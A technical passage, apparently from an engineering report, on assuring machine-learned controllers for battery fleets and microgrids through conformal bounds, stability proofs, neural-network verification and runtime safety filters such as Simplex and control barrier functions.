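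*Conformal Policy Control* makes an upper limit on the density ratio between the old and new behaviour a setting of the controller, instead of estimating the ratio. If the new version makes no day more than twice as likely as the old version did, the miss rate can at most double. To be useful, the limit has to apply to whole days, because a controller that may make each command 1 per cent more likely could make some days 1.7 million times as likely over the day's 1,440 commands. The method also needs a controller that chooses its commands at random, because any changed command from a deterministic network has an infinite ratio.

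The operator could instead recalibrate after every update. In simulation, 9,999 runs take about as long as the regression tests after a modification, so one computer per unit could not keep up with nightly learning. Recalibrating on real days would take 20 days with the 500 units, if they all ran the same version and did not have the same weather.

*Conformal Policy Control* contrasts its method with others that react after the shift has happened. For example, the operator might widen the temperature bound by 0.95 °C after each miss and narrow it by 0.05 °C after each day without one. The bound can stay within a finite range only if these changes nearly cancel, which requires about one miss every 20 days. The long-run miss rate is therefore close to the 5% target under almost any shift, including one that the controller causes. However, the bound widens only after a miss, which may be acceptable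 when a forecast is slightly too low but not when a battery overheats.

### Assumptions behind claims about untested cases

The table sets out what each claim needs and whether someone without access to the controller's internals can check it.

| Claim | Assumption | Can a tester check it from outside? | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day that passed will pass again | Deterministic controller and plant, same version, same starting memory | Partly: a replay with a different result refutes it | Random exploration, an update, unnoticed memory |
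| All days within *m*/*L* of a passed test are safe | *L* is a true upper limit on the rate of change | Refutable by two tests, never confirmable | Switching equipment, hidden memory, an *L* estimated from samples |
| Tests have revealed the controller's full behaviour | Known inputs, a known limit on internal states and a working reset | No: the limit must come from the supplier | More memory than stated, learning in service |
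| At least 95% of future days stay within the conformal bound | Calibration and service days are exchangeable | Partly: past days can reveal a difference, but future days are unknown | Ageing, a new tariff, a new version, reading the average as a bound for each situation |
| At most 1% of future days need a lower power cap | Independent days from the service distribution; a convex design with few settings | Partly: the design is open to inspection, the future distribution is not | Shared weather, distribution shift, a network's weights as the settings |
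| Coverage survives a change in weather or prices | The shift is no larger than the stated distance or ratio | For a few measured features, and only afterwards | Kinds of day absent from the calibration data, a larger shift |
| Coverage survives an update of the controller | The update changes each day's score, or its likelihood, by a limited amount | Only on the days compared | A large change on an untested day, a changed command in a deterministic controller |
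| The long-run miss rate stays at 5% | The operator detects every miss, and the errors are bounded | Yes, by counting misses | Undetected misses, a hazard that allows no misses |

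## Proofs about adaptive laws and trained networks

A tester who cannot see inside the controller has to assume how fast it changes and how much memory it has. Someone with access to its equations or weights can sometimes use them to prove a statement about every input in a region, including untested inputs. For an adaptive controller, the proof concerns the rule that changes its parameters, and for a frozen network, the function that its weights define.

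### A stability proof for a one-parameter plant

Take a microgrid that distributes direct current. When its voltage sags, devices such as motor drives draw more current to keep their power constant, and the sag deepens. Let *x* be the voltage's deviation from its set value and *u* the controller's correction:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x* + *u*

The constant *a* is positive, but nobody knows its value. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, study a plant of this form. Their controller applies *u* = *θx* + *r*, where *r* is a reference signal, and tries to make the plant follow a well-behaved model. Here the model is d*x*ₘ/d*t* = −*x*ₘ + *r*. The plant would match it exactly if *θ* equalled *θ\** = −1 − *a*. Since *a* is unknown, the controller adjusts *θ* using the error *e* = *x* − *x*ₘ:

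d*θ*/d*t* = −*γ* · *e* · *x*

where *γ* is a positive constant. The standard proof looks for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero only when everything is right and never increases. A suitable one is

*W* = *e*²/2 + (*θ* − *θ\**)²/(2*γ*)

Subtracting the model from the plant gives d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + (*θ* − *θ\**)*x*. The rate of change of *W* is therefore

−*e*² + (*θ* − *θ\**)*xe* − (*θ* − *θ\**)*ex* = −*e*²

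The update rule is designed to cancel the terms with the unknown *θ\**. *W* can never rise, so the error and the parameter both stay bounded. The total of *e*² over all time cannot exceed the starting value of *W*, so the error tends to zero.

Suppose *a* and *γ* are both 1, *r* is zero, and the voltage starts 1 V off with *θ* = 0. *W* starts at 2.5, so the deviation cannot exceed √5, or 2.24 V. Solving the equations shows that it peaks at 1.41 V and then dies away. The parameter settles at −2.41 instead of the ideal −2, so the proof guarantees that the deviation vanishes but not that the controller finds the right parameter.

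The proof assumes that *a* is constant, that the correction acts immediately and in a known direction, and that nothing disturbs the plant or the measurement. *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists similar assumptions for controllers that work in time steps: a known delay, an upper limit on the plant's complexity, and a known sign for the effect of a command. If an electrician reversed the connection in the microgrid, the same update rule would make the deviation grow faster and faster.

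### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1981, Rohrs and co-authors showed that adaptive laws with such proofs could become unstable on a plant that differed slightly from the designer's model by having additional fast dynamics. The theorems were correct, but the plant did not meet one of their assumptions. *Adaptive Control* cites this work alongside examples by Egardt (1979) and by Ioannou and Kokotovic (1983), and attributes the instability to particular unmodelled dynamics or to special types of disturbance.

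In the microgrid, this can happen because a real power converter takes time to follow a command. In the ideal plant, any *θ* below −*a* is stable, however large the correction. But suppose the converter responds as a critically damped second-order lag with a natural frequency of 10 radians per second. A fixed *θ* is then stable only between −16.2 and −1, by the stability conditions that Hussain and colleagues derive for such lags. If *θ* is below −16.2, the voltage oscillates with growing amplitude.

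The update rule contains no such limit. With *r* at zero, *e* equals *x* and the rule becomes d*θ*/d*t* = −*γx*², which is never positive, so any ripple in the measured voltage lowers *θ* further. If the ripple is 0.1 V RMS, *θ* falls by 0.01 per second and takes about 23 minutes to drift from −2.4 to −16.2. A ten-minute acceptance test would end before then and show a well-regulated voltage.

### Remedies and their price

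Hussain and colleagues restrict the parameter *θ* to a fixed range using a method called projection, which slows the update as *θ* nears the edge of the range and stops it there. They prove that all signals then stay bounded for any bounded reference if the designer knows an upper limit on |*a*| and the unmodelled dynamics belong to a certain class, which includes those of the plant in the Rohrs counterexample.

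If |*a*| is at most 1 in the microgrid, the range for *θ* must extend beyond ±2 to include the ideal value. It must also stop short of −16.2, so ±3 is a possible choice. With a slower converter, at 2.5 radians per second, the stable range ends at −1.8, so no choice satisfies both conditions.

A proven bound on the error can also be loose. With a reference of at most 1 V and *γ* = 1, the guaranteed limit is at least 37 V for every permitted choice of the other constants. The actual error would normally be far smaller, but an engineer setting an overvoltage trip could not rely on the proof to show that.

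A dead zone stops the update while the error is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.3 V would prevent most of the drift in the microgrid, but the controller would leave errors below 0.3 V uncorrected, and the designer would have to know the size of the ripple in advance. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) develops a design based on dead zones. Its guarantees cover unmodelled dynamics that enter through the same channel as the command. The paper leaves open which other nonlinear plants could have such guarantees.

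More general methods have tended to give weaker guarantees. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) describes a 1988 solution to the general problem of limiting how strongly an adaptive system amplifies disturbances. That solution's bounds grow so fast with parameter uncertainty that they guarantee only negligible robustness. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the models behind adaptive controllers are linear approximations, which may hold only near one operating point.

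The same difficulty arises when the plant model is a neural network. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a model error of up to *δ* · (1 + size of recent outputs + size of recent inputs), provided *δ* is below a threshold. A larger network may fit the plant better and reduce *δ*, but its output can also change more sharply, which lowers the threshold. How the threshold depends on the network's size is still an open question, so a supplier cannot assume that a more accurate model makes the proof easier.

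### A two-neuron network by hand

A frozen network needs a different kind of proof, because it has no update rule and its function is fixed but complicated. Most of the networks in this work use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network sets the battery's power *P* in kilowatts from the hottest cell's temperature *T*:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*T* − 52), *h*₂ = ReLU(*T* − 54), *P* = 40 + 20*h*₁ − 20*h*₂

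The task is to prove the 50 °C rule, that |*P*| stays within 100 kW for every *T* from 50 to 60 °C.

Interval arithmetic is the method that needs the least computation. Over this range *h*₁ lies between 0 and 8 and *h*₂ between 0 and 6, so *P* lies between 40 − 120 = −80 and 40 + 160 = 200. This proves the lower limit but not the upper one. The upper bound of 200 combines the largest *h*₁ with the smallest *h*₂, which never occur at the same temperature.

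Linear bounds keep track of the temperature. A straight line from 0 at 50 °C to 8 at 60 °C lies above *h*₁, so *h*₁ ≤ 0.8(*T* − 50). Any line *α*(*T* − 54) with *α* between 0 and 1 lies below *h*₂. Substituting both gives

*P* ≤ 40 + 16(*T* − 50) − 20*α*(*T* − 54)

With *α* = 1, the right side is at most 120. The best choice, *α* = 0.8, gives 104 at every temperature, which still does not prove the rule.

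The next step is to split the range at 54 °C. Below 54 °C, *h*₂ is zero and *h*₁ is at most 2, so *P* is at most 80. Above 54 °C, both neurons are active and *P* = 40 + 20(*T* − 52) − 20(*T* − 54) = 80. The rule therefore holds at every temperature in the range, with a margin of at least 20 kW.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates these steps for large networks. It can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", where "unknown" means only that the bounds were too loose when the search stopped.

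Mixed-integer optimisation reaches the exact answer by another route. It gives each neuron a variable *b* that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. For the first neuron, whose input *z* = *T* − 52 lies between −2 and 8, the constraints are

*h*₁ ≥ 0, *h*₁ ≥ *z*, *h*₁ ≤ 8*b*, *h*₁ ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *b*)

If *b* is 0, they force *h*₁ to zero, and if *b* is 1, they force it to equal *z*. Two neurons have four on-off combinations. With both off, *P* is 40, and with only the first on or both on, its maximum is 80. The second neuron cannot be on alone, because that would need a temperature both below 52 °C and above 54 °C. A network with 150 neurons has about 10⁴⁵ combinations, so the method works only if the solver can discard most of them without examining them.

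### From power commands to cell temperatures

The proof so far shows that the power command is limited, but the hazard is a hot cell, so a plant model is needed to connect the two. At full power, the hypothetical battery from the simulation example settles 18 °C above its surroundings. At 100 kW, the current is about a fifth as large and the heat a twenty-fifth, so the rise is 0.7 °C. On a 40 °C day, a cell at 50 °C therefore cools at this power. In this model, cells that start below 50 °C can exceed it only by as much as they warm in the minute before the next command.

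This argument would still hold if the battery's resistance were ten times the value assumed in the model. It does not cover faults that the model leaves out, such as a stopped cooling fan, or the network's response to readings outside the 50 to 60 °C range, such as the zero that a broken sensor might send.

For harder plants, Li and colleagues combine the network, the plant model and a Lyapunov function in one calculation to check that the function decreases everywhere in a stated box, apart from a small tolerance near the resting point. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) reviews alternatives, such as calculating a region that contains every state the plant could reach.

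All of these proofs need a model of the plant. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) presents a method for plants whose equations are unknown. The method identifies a model from recorded data, then designs and verifies the controller on that model. The proof therefore depends on how far the model can differ from the plant, which raises the problem of untested cases again.

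### Proofs for power-grid networks

The most relevant experiments concern electricity grids, where researchers train neural networks as fast substitutes for slow calculations. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first framework for proving properties of such networks. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe for grids with 9, 14 and 162 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect).

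For a 162-bus grid, researchers proved that a trained network classified every operating point as unsafe until at least one generator exceeded 65.2 per cent of its range. The correct limit was 66.2 per cent, so the network classified at least one unsafe point as safe, although it had classified 99.7 per cent of test samples correctly.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) then studied networks that choose generator outputs. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest outputs that meet demand within the grid's limits. They used a simplified linear version, DC optimal power flow, and let each load vary between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum.

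They compared the worst violation in 100,000 sampled cases with the worst that mixed-integer optimisation could find. The violation found by optimisation was 6.7 times as large on average, and 32.7 times as large for the lines of a 118-bus grid. On the same grid, the largest violation of a generator limit was 149 MW in the samples and 998 MW with optimisation, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum load.

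These worst cases lay at the edges of the input region. When the researchers trained on the full region and then shrank the permitted region by eight percentage points at each end, the worst violations on three grids fell below a fifth of their original size. A battery supplier could similarly train over a wider range of temperatures than the controller may encounter.

However, the guarantees do not cover every input. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed every neuron that was always on or always off in their samples, which was more than half of them. The search then excluded any input that would switch one of these neurons. The violations it found are real, but an excluded input might cause a larger one. For the same reason, their certificate that a 57-bus grid had no line overloads may not hold for the excluded inputs.

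The full equations for alternating current are harder because they are nonlinear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid that could not establish the worst line overload within five hours. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues have since verified networks for grids of up to 793 buses. They calculate bounds on the worst violations during training and penalise the network for large ones.

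| Study | Buses | Hidden layers | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 | 4 × 100 neurons, all connections kept | No answer after 50 minutes |
| Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis | 162 | 4 × 100 neurons, 80% of weights set to zero | 22 to 30 seconds |
| Venzke and colleagues | 9 to 300 | 3 × 50 neurons, 80% of weights set to zero | 4.8 minutes on average, on a laptop |
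| Giraud and colleagues | 57 to 793 | 3 × 75 to 3 × 250 neurons | Search stopped after 100 or 300 seconds |

The next table shows how the training penalty affects the network that predicts the voltage at every bus of the 793-bus system. It lists violations in "per unit", meaning as multiples of a reference value, which for voltage is the nominal voltage.

| Training | Generator power: worst of 5,000 tests | Generator power: proven limit | Voltage: worst of 5,000 tests | Voltage: proven limit |
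|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.01 | 53 |
| With penalty on bounds | 0.76 | 4.66 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

In tests, the penalty did not improve the results for generator power and made those for voltage slightly worse. Its only benefit was in what the researchers could prove. Even the better network might break a voltage limit by 35 per cent of the nominal voltage, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this may be too much for widespread use. The penalty also lengthened training from about 20 to 28 hours and lowered the accuracy at individual loads from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent.

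Unlike the 2020 limits, which err on the low side, these are upper bounds from a search that ran out of time, so the true worst case may be much smaller. The figure of 53 times the nominal voltage probably reflects loose bounds more than the network's behaviour.

Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional solver. They could not verify line flows for these networks, because the solver works by repeated approximation and there is no fixed formula to bound. A battery controller that passes its output to an optimiser would raise the same problem. Their proofs treat each moment separately and leave to future work the limits that connect successive moments, such as how fast a generator may change its output. Proofs for battery controllers would need to cover such limits, because the hazards build up over many commands.

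### Re-proving after each update

A proof about a frozen network holds for only one set of weights. If the 500 battery controllers learn every night, one option is to prove the 50 °C rule again for each new version. Venzke and colleagues needed 4.8 minutes per proof on average. At that rate, 500 proofs would take 40 hours on one laptop, so two laptops could keep up, whereas repeating the simulated regression tests needed about 580 machines.

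The average hides the slowest proofs, which are the ones that matter. The solver ran for 50 minutes without finishing on the network with all its connections, but took less than one minute on the sparse version. An update can likewise turn an easy proof into one that never finishes. A sensible operator would then keep the previous weights in service until the proof succeeds. Ordinary learning does nothing to keep a network provable, as the limit of 3,820 shows, so the online learner would probably have to include the bounds in its training.

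A new proof also covers only properties that someone has written as formulas. It can replace the regression tests for the 50 °C rule, but it does not show whether the latest update made the controller drive the battery to its voltage limit more often.

### Proving a property of the update rule

The alternative is to prove once that no update can break the rule. The adaptive controller's resistance estimate shows what this involves. If the true resistance is *R\**, its update rule gives

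*R*(new) − *R\** = (1 − *gI*²) · (*R* − *R\**)

The error shrinks only while *gI*² is below 2. When *g* is 10⁻⁵, the current must therefore stay below 447 A. At 500 A, if the true resistance is 25 milliohms and the estimate starts at 20, the next three estimates are 32.5, 13.75 and 41.9. Engineers can find this instability before release with a few lines of algebra, but they would miss it if they tested only at moderate currents.

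If the software confines *R* to between 20 and 40 milliohms, the estimate at 500 A alternates forever between 20 and 32.5 milliohms, which are both wrong but within the range. Hussain and colleagues prove that projection keeps estimates within their range whatever the plant does. A proof of the 50 °C rule that covers the whole range of *R* therefore remains valid after every update.

The same method can work for a network's weights. In the two-neuron network, suppose learning may change each of the two output weights of 20 by up to 5 per cent. The worst case is at 60 °C, where *P* reaches 40 + 21 × 8 − 19 × 6 = 94 kW, so the rule holds after every permitted update. At 10 per cent the worst case is 108 kW and the proof fails. In a network with 10,000 weights, small changes can add up, so the provable range may be too narrow for the controller to learn anything useful.

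Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, limit the learned program to choosing among several fixed controllers, some of them neural networks. For each controller they calculate an invariant set, a region that the plant never leaves under that controller as long as disturbances stay within a stated limit. The program may choose only a controller whose invariant set contains the current state. If it chooses any other, a guard rule replaces the choice with a safe one.

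Safety therefore does not depend on what the switching program has learned, and the same argument would hold if the program kept learning in service. A battery supplier could prove an invariant set for each of three controllers (cautious, normal and aggressive) and let the online learner choose among them each minute. The supplier would then finish all the proofs before operation, as Wilkinson and colleagues say safety assurance assumes. Nightly proofs, by contrast, move part of the verification into service.

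The method limits the learner to choosing among behaviours that someone designed in advance. The invariant sets also depend on the plant model, so a battery may need new ones as it ages, even if no controller has changed. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cruise control and an oscillator with two state variables, both much simpler than a battery plant whose controller must account for the next day's prices and weather.

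## Experiments with monitors and safety filters

The guard rule that Wang and colleagues put around their switching program is an example of a more general design, in which a simpler device between the learned controller and the plant blocks or changes dangerous commands. The learned controller stays unproven. The safety claim depends on the simpler device, so even nightly updates to the learned controller need not affect the claim.

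Hess and colleagues report that ISO/IEC TR 5469 emphasises this kind of monitoring and intervention. In the arrangement they base on it, the learned controller and a backup system each compute a command. A monitor checks predefined safety conditions, and an intervention component decides which command reaches the plant.

### Simplex: switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture has a high-performance controller without a safety proof, a simpler backup controller with one, and a decision module that switches between them. The proof identifies a region of states from which the backup can keep the plant safe indefinitely. The decision module lets the high-performance controller act only while its next command keeps the plant inside that region.

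Suppose the operator of the hypothetical fleet sets an upper limit of 90 per cent on the state of charge. A battery at 89.5 per cent has room for another 5 kWh. The learned controller commands charging at 500 kW for the next minute. At a charging efficiency of 95 per cent, this would store 7.9 kWh and take the battery to 90.3 per cent. The decision module therefore rejects the command and switches control to the backup, which might discharge the battery at 50 kW.

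Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive a switching rule that needs little computation. It uses a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state and that the backup never lets fall below zero. For the battery, *h* could be 90 minus the charge in per cent. The module estimates *h* one control period ahead and switches to the backup if

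*h*(estimated) − *λ* ≤ 0

where *λ* is the largest error the estimate can have. That error limit holds only within a stated range of states, so the module also switches if the plant could leave the range within one period.

A separate rule sets when the learned controller may return. At its current rate of change, *h* must stay above zero for at least *m* more periods, and the plant must be far enough inside its range that reaching the edge would take at least *m* periods even at its fastest possible rate of change. If *m* is 3 and the range ends at 90 per cent, the battery has to fall below 87.6 per cent, because charging at full power adds 0.79 points a minute. Discharging at 50 kW brings it to that level in about 21 minutes. If the backup only stopped charging, the battery would never fall that far, and the learned controller would stay locked out.

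### A neural controller in a simulated microgrid

Damare and colleagues tested their design in a real-time power-systems simulator, on a model microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to the power flow. The voltage had to stay within 3 per cent of 480 V, with a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

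One experiment tested whether the module switches too early. The researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 periods on average, while the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The module therefore restricts the learned controller very little.

They then used an attack algorithm to look for states in which the trained network would give a dangerous command.

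| Sources connected | Backup: time to reach target voltage | Network: time to reach target voltage | Dangerous states found from 100,000 starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the public grid | 102.3 ms | 67.5 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, isolated | 108.8 ms | 76.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, isolated | 115.7 ms | 81.1 ms | 5 |

When the network ran alone, it violated the voltage limit in all 19 dangerous states, and the Simplex design prevented each violation. The module never had to switch in 100 ordinary runs of each arrangement, so the controller would have appeared fast and free of faults in ordinary testing.

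The proof covers an analytical model of the microgrid, and the tests used a simulator in place of the real plant. The model's and simulator's voltages differed by up to 0.08 per cent in the grid-connected case and 0.21 per cent with all three sources. The error limit *λ* does not allow for this difference, but in the grid-connected test the module switched at a voltage 0.46 per cent below the limit, a large enough margin to cover it. The researchers leave noise and uncertain dynamics to future work. They also ran the battery only while it was discharging, reasoning that a charging battery is just another load. The method cannot yet handle a battery that switches between charging and discharging during a run.

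The design allows online learning, and whenever the backup took over, another program retrained the network on what had happened. With *m* set to 3 or 4, the retrained networks no longer failed in any of the dangerous states, but with *m* at 2 some still did. The researchers checked the networks only on the states that had triggered the retraining, so the result does not show that other dangerous states had disappeared. The safety proof does not depend on eliminating them, because the decision module checks every command the same way before and after retraining.

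### Control barrier functions

Switching can be a crude remedy. At 89.5 per cent, the battery could safely have charged at a lower power. Repeated switching near a limit can also make the command jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering. A safety filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the requested command as little as possible.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the standard definition. A function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, some command satisfies

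d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

where *α* is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The plant may approach the limit, but the permitted speed of approach falls to zero as it gets there. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the request.

The battery receives a new command only once a minute, so a version in steps is more suitable. It requires *h* after the next minute to be at least (1 − *γ*) times its present value, with *γ* between 0 and 1. If *γ* is 1, the battery may use all its remaining room in one minute. The highest permitted charging power is then

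*P* = 5 kWh ÷ (0.95 × 1/60 h) ≈ 316 kW

and the filter cuts the 500 kW request to that figure. With *γ* at 0.5 the limit is 158 kW. The more cautious setting also intervenes earlier, reducing a request for full power from 88.4 per cent charge upwards instead of from 89.2.

The filter can fail if it uses the continuous formula with slow updates. If *α*(*h*) is 2*h* per minute, the formula permits 632 kW at 89.5 per cent, which is more than the inverter can deliver. A battery that charges at 500 kW until the next update ends the minute at 90.3 per cent, although every command satisfied the formula when the filter checked it.

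Hess and colleagues illustrate the difference between switching and gradual intervention with a simulated vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The switching filter does not intervene until the last safe point, 3.6 metres from the obstacle, and then brakes fully. By their formula, the barrier filter starts braking at 6.6 metres and brakes less sharply.

A filter can also keep a plant safe but stuck. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* analyses unwanted resting points, endless oscillations and trajectories that grow without limit in filtered systems. A battery could get stuck if its controller, trained without the filter, kept requesting charge when the battery was 90 per cent full. The filter would reduce every request to zero, and the battery would earn nothing until the request changed.

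### Predictive filters

For some hazards, the current distance to a limit is a poor guide because the remedy takes time. Suppose a battery supplies a 300 kW load on an isolated microgrid. Its charge must stay above 10 per cent, and the backup is a diesel generator that takes five minutes to start. If discharging loses 5 per cent of the energy, the battery needs 26 kWh, or 2.6 per cent of its capacity, to carry the load until the generator is running. It must therefore still have at least 12.6 per cent charge after each command.

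At 13.2 per cent charge, the learned controller requests a discharge of 500 kW to supply the load and send 200 kW to a neighbouring microgrid. One minute at that rate would leave 12.3 per cent, too little for the backup plan. The filter reduces the discharge to 324 kW, which covers the load but leaves only 24 kW for the neighbouring microgrid. A filter that checked only the 10 per cent limit would have allowed the full discharge for several more minutes, after which no command could have both supplied the load and kept the charge from falling below the limit.

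According to Hess and colleagues, a predictive filter searches for the command closest to the requested one that still allows a complete planned trajectory to stay within all limits and end in a set of states already known to be safe. That final set can be small and simple, such as "generator running, battery above 10 per cent". The filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and for nonlinear plants engineers may struggle to guarantee that the solver finishes in time. A missed deadline does little harm if the plant then continues with the last plan that passed the check.

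*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can also replace an advance safety proof for the backup controller in a Simplex design. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft although the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. A microgrid operator could similarly let an unverified optimiser plan the generator's start, provided a verified program checks each plan.

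### Computing the safe set

Each of these rules requires knowing the set of states from which the plant can stay safe. For the charge limit, one subtraction gives this set. For larger problems, the most thorough methods divide the state space into a grid and calculate the outcome at every point. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit of these methods at six continuous state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, six variables give 10¹² points, so a battery model with a separate temperature for each of 24 modules is far too large for them.

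The same work also trains a neural network to act as the filter for simulated robots with more than 40 inputs. That filter made safety violations during training much rarer, but it has no formal guarantee. A battery supplier who used such a filter would have to assure a second network.

Wang and colleagues avoid the grid by approximating each neural controller with polynomials and treating the approximation error as an extra disturbance. For one network, a single cubic polynomial gave an error bound of 0.27 on a command range from −1 to 1, and the calculation produced an empty safe set. The approximation was too coarse to prove any state safe, so the empty set did not show that the network was dangerous. Raising the degree to seven reduced the bound only to 0.163, while dividing the state space and fitting a cubic to each part reduced it to 0.102.

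Within the safe sets, their learned switching program tends to choose controllers that need small control inputs. They report that it uses less energy than a single controller. Energy here means the total size of the control inputs, so the result shows that a learner can reduce control effort under a guard rule, but it does not predict savings on an electricity bill.

### Errors in the measured state

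All the battery calculations so far assumed that the filter has the true charge value. If the estimate is 89.5 per cent but the true figure is 90.5, the filter still permits 316 kW, and one minute later the battery is at 91 per cent. The estimate is then 90 per cent, so the filter stops charging and the overshoot stays at one percentage point.

Errors in a battery's estimated charge can accumulate because battery management systems commonly track charge by adding up the measured current. If the sensor reads charging current 1 per cent low but discharging current correctly, and the battery charges by 80 percentage points a day, the error grows by 0.8 points a day until the system recalibrates.

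For this limit, a 20 per cent error in the capacity assumed by the filter's model does less harm than a one-point error in the charge. Suppose ageing has reduced the capacity to 800 kWh and the filter still assumes 1,000. The permitted 5 kWh then adds 0.625 percentage points instead of 0.5, which takes the battery to 90.1 per cent. The filter stops the charging at the next correct reading.

The usual remedy is to tighten the limit by the largest possible estimation error. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a bound on errors in the dangerous direction is enough, since errors in the other direction only make the filter more conservative. If the charge estimate may be up to one point too low, the filter treats 89.5 per cent as 90.5 and blocks charging. This margin leaves 10 kWh of usable capacity unused, and a five-point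 margin would leave 50 kWh unused.

The size of the margin is a compromise between preventing violations and avoiding excessive caution. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) criticises filters with fixed margins because they do not adapt when the error changes and may then permit violations. Filters that protect against every state consistent with the readings avoid this but can become too cautious. The battery operator faces the same choice because the error is small just after recalibration but may be several points a month later.

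Corrections to the estimate can also cause problems. For example, a battery management system might raise its estimate from 89 to 90.5 per cent in one step after reading the cell voltages at rest. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which develops filters for plants with limited commands and uncertain states, finds that such corrections can cause excessive chattering at the edge of the safe set. Adding a further margin for the corrections reduced the chattering.

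### A safety layer on real home batteries

The most relevant physical experiment, reported in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024), took place in Brussels. It used four purpose-built copies of a house's electrical installation, each with a real battery, solar panels and a grid connection. Electric heaters stood in for the household's appliances and a car charger. The experiment rotated four energy management controllers among the installations for 48 days: fixed rules, an optimiser that used forecasts, a decision tree trained in simulation, and a reinforcement learner that continued learning during the trial.

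Each controller set the battery and charger power every 15 minutes. Every five seconds, a safety layer compared these settings with the latest measurements and, if necessary, replaced them with the nearest settings within the limits. For example, if the appliances use 3 kW, the battery charges at 3 kW and the car charges at 7.4 kW, the house draws 13.4 kW. The grid limit was 9.2 kW, so the layer would have to reduce battery and car charging by a total of 4.2 kW.

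If a request was too far from the permitted region, the layer switched the battery to a simple mode that covered the house's own consumption. It then recalculated the charger's power, because charging the car at full power could still have tripped the main breaker.

Both controllers exceeded the limit during the trial, the reinforcement learner by 593.9 Wh in total and the decision tree by 27.1 Wh. The larger figure is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kW for about 36 minutes. The same layer supervised both controllers, so the 22-fold difference shows that the choice of controller still matters when the filter is imperfect. The learner may have exceeded the limit by more because it ran the houses closer to it, where a sudden load between two checks, or an error in the layer's calculation, is enough to cause a breach.

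Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the layer makes online training safe if its constraints are accurate, but they also call it error-prone. The constraint in their formula sums active power, but a breaker responds to current. For the same active power, an appliance draws 11 per cent more current at a power factor of 0.9 than at unity. The installation had no working measurement of the power factor on each circuit.

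The experiment gave little commercial reason to accept the extra risk. Fixed rules, the optimiser and the decision tree differed in cost by no more than 0.6 per cent. The learner cost 25.5 per cent more, but it was still in training, and a longer trial might have favoured it.

### The filter as a safety function

The survey by Hess and colleagues, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asks what a filter contributes under functional-safety standards. It writes the risk as a product:

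rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that it leads to a critical event × chance that nothing can control the event × chance of severe harm

A filter can reduce the third factor to zero only under ideal assumptions, which require engineers to know every possible disturbance and measure the state exactly. In practice, according to the survey, a filter can reduce the factor but not eliminate it.

According to the survey, filters should also reduce testing, because a single proof could cover a whole class of situations, but it gives no measurements and leaves the question open. It also states that certifying the safe set may take as much effort as validating the controller itself. That seems unlikely for the 90 per cent charge limit, because a reviewer can check the whole filter in an afternoon, but quite plausible for a predictive filter with a thermal model and a numerical solver.

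Whether a filter needs its own SIL depends on the failure rate the operator claims for it and on whether a separate trip covers the hazard. A controller that maximises revenue may push against the charge limit daily, so the filter's dangerous failures are measured per hour. Without a SIL, the filter belongs to the EUC control system, and the operator cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 44 failures a year across the fleet. If each failure leads to a demand on the separate trip, which has a PFD of 0.005, the fleet has 0.22 hazardous events a year. This is below the 0.5 allowed by the earlier tolerance of 0.001 per unit. An operator who can demonstrate the 10⁻⁵ rate may therefore manage without a SIL for the filter. The filter needs one if the operator claims a lower rate, or if there is no separate trip.

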